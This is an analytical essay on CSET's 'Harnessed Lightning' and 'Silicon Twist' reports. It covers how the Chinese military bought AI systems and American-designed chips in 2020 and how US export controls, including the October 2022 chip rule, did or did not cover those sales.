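# CSET's "Harnessed Lightning" (2021) and US controls on AI chips reaching the Chinese military

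## How US export controls treated the Chinese military before October 2021

*Harnessed Lightning*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examines the artificial intelligence (AI) equipment that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy and the companies that supply it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, published the report in October 2021. The researchers started with more than 66,000 purchasing notices that PLA units and state-owned arms companies issued in 2020. They picked out 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and identified 273 suppliers, only 8 percent of which appeared on the US government lists they checked. This finding mattered for policy because the US was trying to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military mainly by listing the organisations that could not have them.

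### AI chips and where they come from

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running machine-learning systems. These systems need vast numbers of simple multiplications, most of which can be done at the same time, and general-purpose processors do them slowly. Three kinds of chip are faster: the graphics processor (GPU), originally built to draw images on screens; the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits a customer can rearrange after buying it; and the application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), built for a single job. Khan (2021), in the January 2021 CSET policy brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, singles out leading-edge server versions because they make it affordable to train the most capable systems.

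Khan found that American companies designed all the server-grade GPUs and FPGAs on the market at the time, and most of the ASICs for training. Nvidia and AMD, however, own no factories and send their designs to contract manufacturers abroad. Only three companies ran state-of-the-art factories: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea, and Intel, which mostly made its own designs. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, was three generations behind and produced little even at that level. Fedasiuk and colleagues therefore describe the PLA as wholly dependent on AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea.

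This split complicates export control, because a chip can travel from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Shenzhen without entering the United States. Two rules extend US law to such chips. The first, the de minimis rule, measures how much controlled American content a foreign-made product contains. For chips bound for China, the allowance was zero for controlled types other than memory and 25 percent for the rest. Khan pointed out that the calculation excluded design blueprints once a factory had turned them into a physical chip, so the most American part of the product was not counted.

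The foreign direct product rule covers a chip made abroad if the manufacturer used certain controlled American equipment, software or technical data to make it. In 2020 the US government expanded the rule for one company, Huawei, and TSMC complied because no advanced factory could operate without American machines. The government could therefore restrict sales of chips made almost anywhere, provided it knew which buyer to target.

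### Aiming at the buyer, the use or the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A BIS export licence permits a shipment that the rules would otherwise forbid. Many commercial goods don't need one. When a licence is required, officials may review the application case by case or apply a "presumption of denial", under which they usually refuse it. The requirement can still apply after goods leave the United States, including when they are resold from a third country or transferred between two companies inside China.

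Regulators can base a license requirement on who will receive the goods (an end-user control), what the goods will be used for (an end-use control), or the goods' measured capabilities, whoever buys them (a performance threshold).

A distributor in Shenzhen might order forty server GPUs from an American company and list the customer as a university that models the weather, while planning to resell the GPUs to a PLA laboratory that simulates missile flight.

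Under an end-user control, the seller's compliance officer checks whether the distributor or the university is on a list. Neither is, so the cards ship. An end-use control prohibits the missile work, but the officer has only the order form to go on, and it says the cards are for weather modelling. Unless something looks wrong, such as a delivery address inside a military compound, the cards ship in this case too. Under a performance threshold, the officer checks the chip's specifications. If they exceed the limit, the order needs a licence whatever the stated use. However, a genuine university modelling weather would need the same licence, and a smuggler could still try to route the cards through a third country.

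Before 2021, the United States had once limited exports of computer chips by performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, according to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015). Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, wrote that he had argued against those limits while in office because they were hurting the American computer industry on which his agency relied.

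Khan gave similar advice in 2021. He wanted the United States and its allies to refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres and companies working with the military, while still allowing peaceful commercial sales. He noted that private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state was subsidising its own chip industry by about $15 billion a year. A broad ban would cut off money that kept American chipmakers ahead. The argument is good as long as sellers can tell the two groups of customers apart.

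### Lists of names, and one rule without a list

"Harnessed Lightning" checked the PLA's suppliers against three lists, of which only the Entity List, kept by BIS, controls exports. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, can add an organisation by majority vote if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. Removing one takes a unanimous vote. The effect of a listing depends on its terms. Exporters needed a licence to send any item under BIS's jurisdiction to the Chinese supercomputing organisations listed in 2015 and 2019, including goods that other buyers in China could get without one.

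The requirement applies whether the listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). So if the missile laboratory in the imagined sale were on the list, the distributor's resale would be illegal, although someone would have to notice it before the rule could be enforced.

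The other two lists concern money and reputation:

- The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies (the NS-CMIC List) bars Americans from investing in the securities of the companies on it. It does not stop anyone from selling those companies a chip.
- The Defense Department's Section 1260H list, which Congress ordered in the defence budget law for 2021, exists to tell Americans which companies may have ties to the Chinese military. It is a warning and contains no export ban, although Fedasiuk and colleagues note that executive orders extended the Treasury's investment limits to companies on it.

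Two of the three lists therefore did not prevent a Chinese arms company named on them from buying American processors.

A list of named companies also goes out of date and can miss a listed company's affiliates. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sugon, a supercomputer maker that had openly acknowledged military customers, to its Entity List. To cover the chip businesses connected with Sugon, officials had to trace the ownership and list three more companies individually, as the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) sets out. In April 2021 BIS added seven more organisations, four of them national supercomputing centres (Federal Register, 2021).

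One rule applied to companies whether or not they were on a government list. Since 2007, BIS had required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew they were going to a military use in China. In April 2020 it widened this military end-user rule, effective that June, to cover military users as well, whatever they wanted the goods for. The definition of military users included the armed forces and any company whose work was meant to support military uses. On paper, that covered even little-known private suppliers. But the rule applied only to a fixed set of goods, and only where the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that they were for a military use or user. US policy, as Fedasiuk and colleagues summarise it, was to presume denial when companies applied to send security-related items to known military users, so its effect depended largely on whether a buyer had been identified as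 military.

To help exporters, BIS published a separate Military End User List in December 2020, which began with 58 Chinese and 45 Russian organisations. The list was not meant to be complete, so exporters still had to investigate customers who were not on it, and could break the rule by selling to one of them. Fedasiuk and colleagues did not check this list, so their 8 percent figure is the share of suppliers restricted by name under the three lists they did check. It does not measure how many suppliers the wider rule might have covered.

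### Military-civil fusion

All of these controls on buyers depend on a visible difference between military and civilian buyers, which Chinese policy aims to reduce. Military-civil fusion, the effort to draw civilian companies, universities and technology into military development, has roots in the 1980s. Fedasiuk and colleagues trace it through a series of recent state plans, including the 2017 national AI plan, that encourage technology to move in both directions between the civilian and military sectors. State-backed investment funds, technology brokers and an official AI industry alliance support the effort.

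An exporter may not notice when a Chinese customer starts working for the military. A software company that sells image recognition to hospitals can win a navy contract, and its website, staff and orders for graphics cards will still look much as they did before. The USCC, the congressional advisory commission on China, later called the fusion policy "a unique challenge to export controls" in *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls*. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, went further. It argued that fusion makes it impossible to target the Chinese military effectively without also targeting Chinese commercial industry.

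That conclusion depends on military-civil fusion working, and in 2021 not everyone thought it did. Yoram Evron, a scholar whom "Harnessed Lightning" cites as a dissenting view, held that Beijing had not created the conditions for civilian companies to take part in military procurement on a large scale. If Evron was right, a list of the big state-owned arms groups and their subsidiaries would catch most of the important suppliers, but it would miss private companies if they were already doing much of the selling.

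### The Intel case

The best-known test of a ban on a named buyer began in August 2014, when the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for particular supercomputer projects with Inspur, a Chinese customer. Intel told The Register that it applied and the department refused. This first step covered specific projects, so it was closer to an end-use control than to a ban on a named buyer.

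In February 2015 BIS targeted specific buyers by adding the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), an institution under China's top military command, and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List. NUDT had used American processors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, the latter then the world's fastest publicly known supercomputer. US officials believed both machines supported work on nuclear explosives. The terms were milder than usual because officials would consider licence applications for the four organisations case by case, without presuming refusal.

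The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published NUDT's listing without advance notice, explaining that organisations that saw a listing coming might rush to buy items, or set up aliases and change their addresses. By June 2019, BIS had found that NUDT was procuring items under the alias "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list. The alias did little to hide the university's identity, since *guofang keji* is Chinese for "defence technology". BIS added the alias and the addresses to the entry, and licence applications under the revised entry face a presumption of denial.

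What NUDT bought under that name is less certain than later retellings suggest, because the 2019 rule mentions only "items". The claim that these included the banned processors comes from CSIS, which says that the 2015 ban ended direct sales but was "completely ineffective" against sales through shell companies, and that NUDT went on to build new supercomputers with the latest Xeons. Within weeks of the listing, The Register had predicted that a shell company could easily buy the chips on the open market and ship them to China. Neither the BIS rule nor the CSIS account quantifies the purchases. The case is good evidence that a ban on a named buyer can be evaded, even when the buyer is a famous military university, but it doesn't show how much the ban raised NUDT's costs or slowed its work.

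### What nobody had counted

In 2021, officials who wanted to close such leaks had little information about how the PLA was using AI. The PLA guarded the details of its actual capabilities, and most studies, as CSET observed in its summary of the report, dealt with what the PLA hoped to do rather than what it already had. A typical example, Bassler and Noon's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021), appeared only weeks before the report. It surveyed writings by Chinese military theorists on "intelligentization", the PLA's term for transforming warfare through AI and automation. One theorist expected Star Wars to "become a reality". Bassler and Noon cautioned that such writings were not authoritative and that the PLA had not yet settled on a definition of the term or a formal plan.

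Research based on essays about the future of war is useful for judging what Chinese officers want. It could not settle the disagreement over military-civil fusion, which depends on who wins the contracts. It also could not help a committee decide whom to list next, because officials need the name of a seller and the essays do not provide one.

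## October 2021: what the Chinese military's purchase records showed

Purchasing notices usually include the seller's name, unlike essays about future war. Fedasiuk and colleagues studied notices from 2020, and what they could learn depended a good deal on which ones they kept for analysis.

### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

CSET's collection runs from 30 March to 1 December 2020 and holds 66,207 notices. Many record only a wish: a unit describes something it needs, asks for prices or invites bids. Fedasiuk and colleagues used these requests as background and based their counts on contract awards. There were 21,086 awards for equipment, a category that includes software and electronic components. About one in eight carried a confidential or secret marking and gave few details. Setting those aside left 18,354 public awards, for everything from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete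 combat drones. (The report's own table of notices adds up to 18,573 public awards, a difference too small to matter here.)

In a competitive purchase, the notice typically ranks two or three bidders, and the researchers counted the one marked "number one" as the winner, according to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. The notice shows which bidder the buyer chose, but not whether the goods arrived. The buyer may be a state-owned arms company rather than a military unit, because official records treat these companies as extensions of the PLA. The biggest buyer of AI equipment in the data was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which makes rockets and missiles and, with its subsidiaries, awarded 82 of the contracts.

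To find the AI purchases, the researchers searched the titles of the 18,354 public awards for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "prediction", "robot", "learning" and the English abbreviation "AI". They then read the 523 matches by hand. "Learning" had matched military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" had matched drilling equipment. They removed 180 contracts, leaving 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

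"Harnessed Lightning" uses a broad definition of AI, and some of the 343 contracts it counts probably involve no machine learning. The definition covers off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution. The cheapest contract with a stated price, at about $1,300, was for a sound-and-light alarm system. One of the electronic warfare contracts was for devices that automatically switch fibre-optic lines. Fedasiuk and colleagues concede that Chinese engineers often blur "unmanned" and "autonomous", and that it is rarely clear from the notices what makes a product intelligent.

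A title search can also miss contracts, since a unit may buy machine-learning software without using any of the 14 keywords. The researchers checked for this using Elicit, a research assistant that the laboratory Ought had built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. They trained it on the 523 labelled contracts and ran it on 1,000 rows of the original dataset. It flagged a few extra contracts, but none involved AI. This is mildly reassuring, although every example Elicit had been trained on contained one of the keywords.

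The researchers used Elicit again to check how they had sorted the contracts by military application. Its labels matched theirs in 50 percent of cases. One researcher then reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, and on a second run the match rose to 62 percent. Where the labels still differed, the researchers kept their own. The largest category held 35 percent of the 343 contracts, so a program that put every contract there would have matched the researchers' labels about a third of the time. The ChinAI newsletter, in a review that appears in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021), found the initial result funny but took the exercise as a sign of how hard the team had tried to double-check its work. That seems fair, but the counts by application are still approximate.

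CSET released the text of all 343 notices, apart from passages that the PLA had blanked out and details that CSET removed, including the source of the data. Outsiders can therefore question whether a given notice should have been included, but they cannot recalculate the 1.9 percent because the release leaves out the other 18,000 or so public awards.

### What the contracts were for

Drones and other autonomous vehicles accounted for 121 contracts, most of them for aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, such as analyzing satellite images, and 38 were for maintenance and logistics, including a $275,000 "intelligent packaging system" for bullets. Information and electronic warfare accounted for 29. Simulation and training, command and control, and automated target recognition had between 14 and 22 each.

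These counts contradict a sentence in the report's conclusion, which says that "a plurality" of the contracts were for information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. By the researchers' own labels, contracts for vehicles outnumbered those four to one.

The small number for command and control, 15, is also a poor guide to the PLA's priorities. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most significant such projects are secret, so they supplemented the records with company advertisements. Advertisements are much weaker evidence than awards, and they could not confirm that the PLA had bought every product they describe.

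### Turning a share of contracts into a sum of money

The report's most quoted estimate is that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with published detail, 41 percent of the budget went on equipment. The researchers assumed that this share had not changed, which gives about $86 billion for 2021. AI contracts made up 1.9 percent of public awards, and 1.9 percent of $86 billion is $1.6 billion.

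The notices record far less money. Only 205 of the 343 state a price, and those prices add up to $49 million. (A footnote gives the sum as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a slip for about 350 million.) If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, about $240,000 each, and buying continued at the same pace all year, the total would be roughly $123 million, less than a tenth of the estimate.

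Everything beyond that comes from assuming that AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending. A buyer might award 100 contracts, two for AI software at $240,000 each and 98 for spare parts at $10,000 each. AI would then be 2 percent of the contracts but 33 percent of the spending. If one of the spare-parts contracts were instead for a $50 million aircraft, AI would still be 2 percent of the contracts but less than 1 percent of the spending. Knowing which case is closer to the truth would require the average price of the PLA's other contracts, which the report does not give.

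Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor because, they argue, much of the money for a young technology is in research budgets and the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. Both points are plausible. The largest public AI contract was worth only $3 million, so any AI project on the scale of a major weapons programme must be missing from the public contracts. But the $86 billion also includes secret spending on expensive things unrelated to AI. If AI's share of the hidden spending is below 1.9 percent, the true figure could be lower than $1.6 billion.

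The estimate depends just as much on which buyers are counted. The PLA's five main service branches awarded 188 of the AI contracts, which made up 5 percent of the branches' public awards. Applying 5 percent to the same equipment budget would give $4.3 billion. The estimate is best read as a rough guess that spending is in the billions, if the method is sound at all.

The report takes its upper limit from an earlier CSET estimate of at most $2.7 billion for defence-related AI research in 2018. The resulting range runs from $1.6 billion, which covers equipment purchases, to $2.7 billion, which covers research. Fedasiuk and colleagues judged this roughly on par with US military spending, which they put at $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Since their Chinese count includes drones, it is fairer to compare it with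 the two American figures combined, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. On that basis, the United States was probably spending more.

The estimate is rough, but it improved on what Washington had been using. The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* compared it with a widely repeated projection that the Chinese government would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020. That projection came from a US Air Force general's speech in 2018, and nobody had ever substantiated it.

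### "Extraordinary progress"

The Record's headline took the phrase "extraordinary progress" from the report's executive summary, where it describes the PLA's procurement of AI systems. CSET noted that National Defense Magazine also used the phrase.

Eight months of records from a single year cannot show progress because there is no earlier count to compare them with. The same summary describes AI as a small fraction of the PLA's purchasing. The records do support the narrower claim that by 2020, PLA units were buying AI products on the open market, often from young private companies. They don't show whether the products worked or whether soldiers used them.

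*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), also published by CSET, studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers, defence engineers and academics discussed obstacles to military AI. Most of the experts believed the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought might be an overstatement.

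Many of the complaints were about data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI weapons, and data from exercises is a poor substitute. Other writers worried about low-quality sensors, communication links too slow to carry drone video, and a shortage of common standards and testing methods. Several doubted that commanders could trust a system that cannot explain its recommendations.

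The Dalian Naval Academy appears in both studies. Fedasiuk and colleagues found a maker of software for monitoring public opinion that listed the academy as a customer, and quoted research from the academy on using deep learning to guide missiles. Bresnick cites experts from the same academy who complained that some military data exists only on paper and that people seldom digitise it, which leaves it unusable for software or deep learning.

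Bresnick's evidence is also skewed. He read 130 articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers, so the study cannot show how common such pessimism was. He also warns that many of the writers worked outside the PLA, and that those with inside knowledge would be unlikely to publish it. Some had reasons to stress the gaps. For example, the writer who called for state support for sensor makers was vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance. But criticising the PLA in print can damage a Chinese writer's career, which makes the criticism more believable.

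The two studies suggest that the PLA was buying AI readily but struggling to make it useful. A few of the articles mentioned limits on computing power or the need for home-grown semiconductors, but chips were not among Bresnick's main categories of obstacle. This affects how much a chip embargo could achieve, because the PLA would still have other problems, such as a lack of combat data, however many Nvidia processors it had.

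### The suppliers

Of the 343 contracts, 331 named a winner, and these came to 273 different suppliers. Most won a single contract, and no supplier won more than four. Fedasiuk and colleagues looked up each one on its own website, on job boards and in Chinese ownership databases, and classed 166 of them, or 61 percent, as private companies. About a quarter were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and most of the rest were universities and state research institutes. (At one point the report gives 61 percent as the private companies' share of contracts. The figure matches their share of suppliers.)

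The private companies were mostly young and small. Nearly two-thirds had opened since 2010, and most had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital. *Harnessed Lightning* presented the number of private suppliers as a challenge to sceptics of military-civil fusion such as Yoram Evron. The records show that many private companies took part, but not that they did the most important work, because a $1,300 alarm counts for as much as a $3 million drone platform and secret contracts are missing. CSET's later study of 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, however, found that state-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties still led.

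Only 22 suppliers, or 8 percent, appeared by name on a US list. Fedasiuk and colleagues separately counted suppliers that were not listed themselves but belonged to a listed company. For example, if CASC owned a small sensor maker and a list named only CASC, the sensor maker would count as a supplier whose "parent is listed" and would not be part of the 8 percent. An exporter who searched for the sensor maker's name in a screening program would find nothing, and would have to trace its ownership to see the connection.

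Including such subsidiaries raises the share noticeably. About 45 suppliers, roughly twice the headline number, were either on the list with the widest reach or had a parent company that was. The other 83.5 percent had no visible link to that list.

The US government would probably have struggled to keep up with the PLA's suppliers by adding the missing names. There were 251 of them, and most had won only one contract in eight months. An award notice identifies a company as a military supplier only after the PLA has chosen it, and the next notice may well name a new one.

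### What the report established about chips

"Harnessed Lightning" became part of the argument over chip exports, but it contains very little about chips. The main evidence is a short passage near the end, where Fedasiuk and colleagues state that PLA units and state-owned arms companies were buying systems that used advanced processors from Nvidia and from Xilinx, an American designer of FPGAs. They add that these buyers sometimes purchased just the processors, through intermediary companies.

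The passage does not give the number of chips or name the units, intermediaries or chip models. The researchers write of "myriad" contracts for American-designed chips, but they explain that computing hardware was not the original focus of their analysis and refer readers to a forthcoming study. That study, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, later counted 97 chips in the same records.

The named examples elsewhere in the report are suggestive, but none documents a chip sale to the PLA. In November 2020 a unit of the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and information warfare, ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech. The company's products used Nvidia processors, including the Tesla P40, a GPU. However, a footnote links the Nvidia hardware specifically to the company's image recognition system, whose web page showed an Nvidia-branded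 module. The text system the PLA ordered may well have run on the same hardware, but the contract does not show whether it did.

Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua is the clearest example of an intermediary. In August 2020 it won a contract to supply CASC with intelligent sensor equipment. A business directory describes it as a dealer in imported instruments and meters, mostly American and Japanese. CASC was on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, but Zhongtian Yonghua was not on any such list. The contract was for measuring equipment, not AI chips, and "Harnessed Lightning" does not identify which products CASC received or who made them.

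"Harnessed Lightning" also describes foreign help that involved no hardware shipments, so controls on chip exports would not have affected it. The PLA Navy's submarine academy bought ship-tracking data from Elane, a Chinese company that advertised a service using the satellites of Orbcomm, an American operator. The AI company 4Paradigm, which won a Ground Force contract for software to support battlefield decisions, was doing database research with Intel.

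The evidence that the PLA depended wholly on foreign-designed AI chips is also weaker than the claim's wording suggests. "Harnessed Lightning" cites a 2018 estimate by researchers at a Chinese ministry that China relied on imports for more than 90 percent of its high-end chips. That estimate covers all of China, not just the PLA. One of the sample notices in the appendix concerns an accelerator card for testing on Shenwei, a Chinese processor and operating system platform. A single notice does not refute the claim, but it suggests that at least one buyer was looking at alternatives.

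### A gap without a proposal

When CSET announced a launch event for "Harnessed Lightning" with the retired general who had first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, it advertised the report as highlighting gaps in US export control policy. The report has no recommendations section and does not propose how to close those gaps.

In "Harnessed Lightning", Fedasiuk and colleagues blame "lapses in due diligence and situational awareness" for some of the PLA's access to American technology, which implies that exporters and officials could have caught more by checking buyers more closely. Closer checks would not have helped with a company that had yet to win its first PLA contract.

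"Harnessed Lightning" did not endorse a general cutoff. It predicted that a serious shortage of advanced chips would slow the PLA's adoption of AI if China kept struggling to make its own. But it passed on a warning from other American experts that cutting off the Chinese military could strengthen China's chip industry, and it advised against taking such a decision lightly. The forthcoming hardware study then had the working title "One in the Chamber: Managing the Chinese Military's Access to AI Chips", which suggested that any proposals would come there.

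## 2022: a second report and the first nationwide limits on AI chips

In June 2022 CSET published *Silicon Twist*, the hardware study it had promised. Fedasiuk wrote it with Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu. They searched for processors in the same 2020 purchase records that "Harnessed Lightning" had searched for AI projects. *Silicon Twist* also made policy proposals, which the earlier report had not.

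### Ninety-seven chips

The researchers searched about 21,000 equipment notices for terms such as GPU and microprocessor and found 323 contracts, according to Zafar's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. Only 24 of these explicitly mentioned GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs. Eleven of those named a specific product from Intel, Nvidia or AMD (which had since bought Xilinx), usually with a quantity.

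CSET's summary gives a total of 97 identifiable chips, nearly all from four American designers: Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon, although the balance might be different in secret purchases.

Ninety-seven chips is very few, enough to fill about a dozen eight-GPU machines if all of them were server GPUs. The true number is probably higher, because some contracts gave no quantity and the secret ones are missing. The study is therefore better evidence of how the PLA bought chips than of how many it had. CSET's one-page version overstates the findings by saying the cases "prove" that the Chinese military gains access to American-designed chips through intermediaries. As Zafar notes, according to the full study, CSET could not determine whether the products reached the PLA.

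Seven Chinese companies won the contracts. Nvidia's website listed one of them, Sitonholy of Tianjin, as a partner. Sitonholy called itself an authorised Nvidia distributor and said its clients included 80 percent of the Chinese universities working on AI. In April 2020 it won a contract to supply Nvidia's Titan V GPUs to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, according to The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022). The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that Sitonholy was still an Nvidia "elite partner" in 2022, when it won a bid to supply data-processing accelerators to a unit of what is now the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

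Beijing Hengsheng Technology looks more like a front company. The Epoch Times reports that a CASC subsidiary chose it in August 2020 to supply Nvidia TX1 and Xilinx Virtex-7 processors. Dozens of other Beijing consulting companies had registered the same two contact email addresses as Hengsheng. That is suspicious, but one agent could have handled the paperwork for many small firms.

### Why the sales were probably legal

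The imagined distributor in Shenzhen had to lie about its customer. Sitonholy may not have needed to, even though nobody could mistake the Academy of Military Sciences for a civilian buyer. *Silicon Twist* concluded that probably none of the 97 chips would have required an export licence from the United States or any other government. A FedScoop article that CSET republished gives the reasons:

- None of the seven suppliers was on the Entity List or the Military End User List.
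- Most of the purchases were of GPUs, which were not a controlled commodity.
- The military end-user rule, which could cover unlisted buyers, did not apply to foreign-made chips shipped from outside the United States, even if an American company had designed them.
- No other country specifically regulated chip exports to China, except for some FPGAs covered by international agreements.

These reasons weaken the claim in "Harnessed Lightning" that the PLA's access was partly due to lapses in due diligence. An exporter in Taiwan could have checked every list, identified the final customer, and still lawfully shipped a GPU.

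### Pursue the dealers, ban the trade or control the chip

The US government could have added the seven suppliers to the Entity List. *Silicon Twist* compared this approach to "whack-a-mole" because the PLA had many other potential vendors and chips are hard to trace. Chips in transit "do not carry an easily observable signature", according to the study, as quoted in Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022).

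Stopping dealers from selling chips to the PLA would not end its indirect access to them, because military units often buy finished AI systems from universities and private companies. A developer can buy GPUs as an ordinary civilian customer, use them to train image-recognition software, and sell the military only the software. Fedasiuk and colleagues judged end-user controls "likely insufficient" to limit the PLA's access to AI chips. They expected that blocking sales only to the PLA and the big state-owned arms companies would barely affect the quality of the AI systems the PLA could buy. The records do not show how many of those systems depended on American chips, but the argument fits the earlier finding that the PLA bought AI products from 273 suppliers, of which 8 percent were listed.

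An embargo on all AI chips would cover civilian developers too. The researchers objected to it mainly on economic grounds. China consumed about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and AI chip sales there were between $2.5 billion and $5 billion in 2021, according to NicolasR in *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report*. AMD, Nvidia and Intel each earned 25 to 27 percent of their revenue in China. The researchers warned of "severe and potentially catastrophic consequences" for the American chip industry if the government suddenly imposed an embargo. They also thought it would be extremely difficult to persuade Taiwan and South Korea to join.

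The revenue shares overstate how much money an embargo on AI chips would have put at risk, because they count everything the three companies sold in China, including ordinary computer processors.

*Silicon Twist* instead recommended controls based on the "physical and technical characteristics" of chips. Congress would authorise them, the Commerce Department would design them, and allies would adopt them too, particularly Taiwan and South Korea, where the factories were. A 2018 law required the department to list emerging and foundational technologies, and CSET also urged it to publish that list and include high-end chips.

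Under this plan, export approval would still have depended on the customer. In one version, the Commerce Department would identify the types of chip relevant to training AI, and the countries that made them would screen the intended customers before export. This would have closed the gap for foreign-made GPUs, but it would not have stopped a civilian developer from later selling its software to the PLA, or a front company with a convincing story from getting chips.

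The researchers proposed gathering better information, including through a larger government effort to collect and analyse Chinese-language public sources. Fedasiuk told FedScoop that this was "a resource problem" and that the US government needed more analysts who could read Chinese and understood China's defence industry.

Fedasiuk was less worried than some other experts that restrictions would push China to build up its own chip industry. "Harnessed Lightning" had passed on that warning, but he now said China was already spending so heavily that its effort seemed "dialed up to 11". The study itself was more tentative. Its summary says there are too many unknowns to answer confidently whether the United States should even try to manage the PLA's access to chips.

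### The August letters

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia disclosed the notice five days later. The restriction also covered systems containing those chips, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* (2022). About $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales for the quarter were at risk.

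AMD received a similar notice. It stopped shipping its MI250 chip to China but did not expect the restriction to affect the older MI100 (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*).

The Commerce Department had sent Intel a letter of this kind in 2014, restricting processors for particular Chinese supercomputers. With the 2022 letters, officials restricted the chips for every customer in China without first trying to identify the military ones. The stated purpose was still military. Silicon UK's *US Instructs AMD, Nvidia To Halt AI Shipments To China* (2022) quotes the government's concern that the chips might go to a "military end use" or "military end user".

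### The rule of 7 October

On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that applied to exporters generally, whereas a letter binds only the company that receives it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out the rule, and its chip controls took effect on 21 October. Exporters needed a licence to send chips above a set performance level, or computers containing them, to anyone in China, and BIS would review applications for these chips under a presumption of denial. BIS expected the new requirements for advanced chips and computers to add about 1,600 licence applications a year.

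A chip falls under the control only if it meets two conditions. The first is that it can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions and excluding connections to volatile memory. This speed matters for AI because developers train large models on many chips at once, and slow connections leave chips idle while they wait for one another's results.

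For the other condition, the exporter multiplies the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip is processing. The result must be 4,800 or more. Including the length makes chips that do many rough calculations comparable with chips that do fewer, more precise ones. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

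NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same result:

- 312 × 16 = 4,992
- 624 × 8 = 4,992

The data sheet also lists speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but these don't count under the rule. The A100's link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The chip therefore exceeds the calculation limit by 4 percent and exactly meets the communication limit. BIS evidently set the limits to cover the A100, as the August letter had. A chip with the same computing power and a slightly slower link would have fallen outside the rule, a gap that BIS later closed.

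The limits don't cover the older chips in CSET's two reports. The best comparison is the V100, Nvidia's leading server GPU before the A100. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021) lists its link speed as 300 gigabytes per second, half the limit for link speed, which exempts it regardless of its computing power. Neither the Titan V, a desktop card from the V100's generation, nor the Tesla P40, from the generation before, had a faster link.

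The new thresholds would therefore not have stopped Sitonholy's sale to the Academy of Military Sciences. BIS also created a lower category for chips that can perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange data at 150 gigabytes per second, but this required licences for countries such as Iran and North Korea, not for China generally. The October rule was aimed at the chips China would want next. The main obstacle to obtaining the GPUs named in CSET's reports was still the controls on buyers and uses, which *Silicon Twist* had found inadequate.

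### Foreign factories, supercomputers and the Entity List

The rule closed the loophole for foreign-made chips above the thresholds. Its new version of the foreign direct product rule covered such chips if they were made with certain American technology, software or equipment and the exporter knew they were going to China. An A100 shipped from Taiwan to Shenzhen now needed an American licence even if it never passed through the United States.

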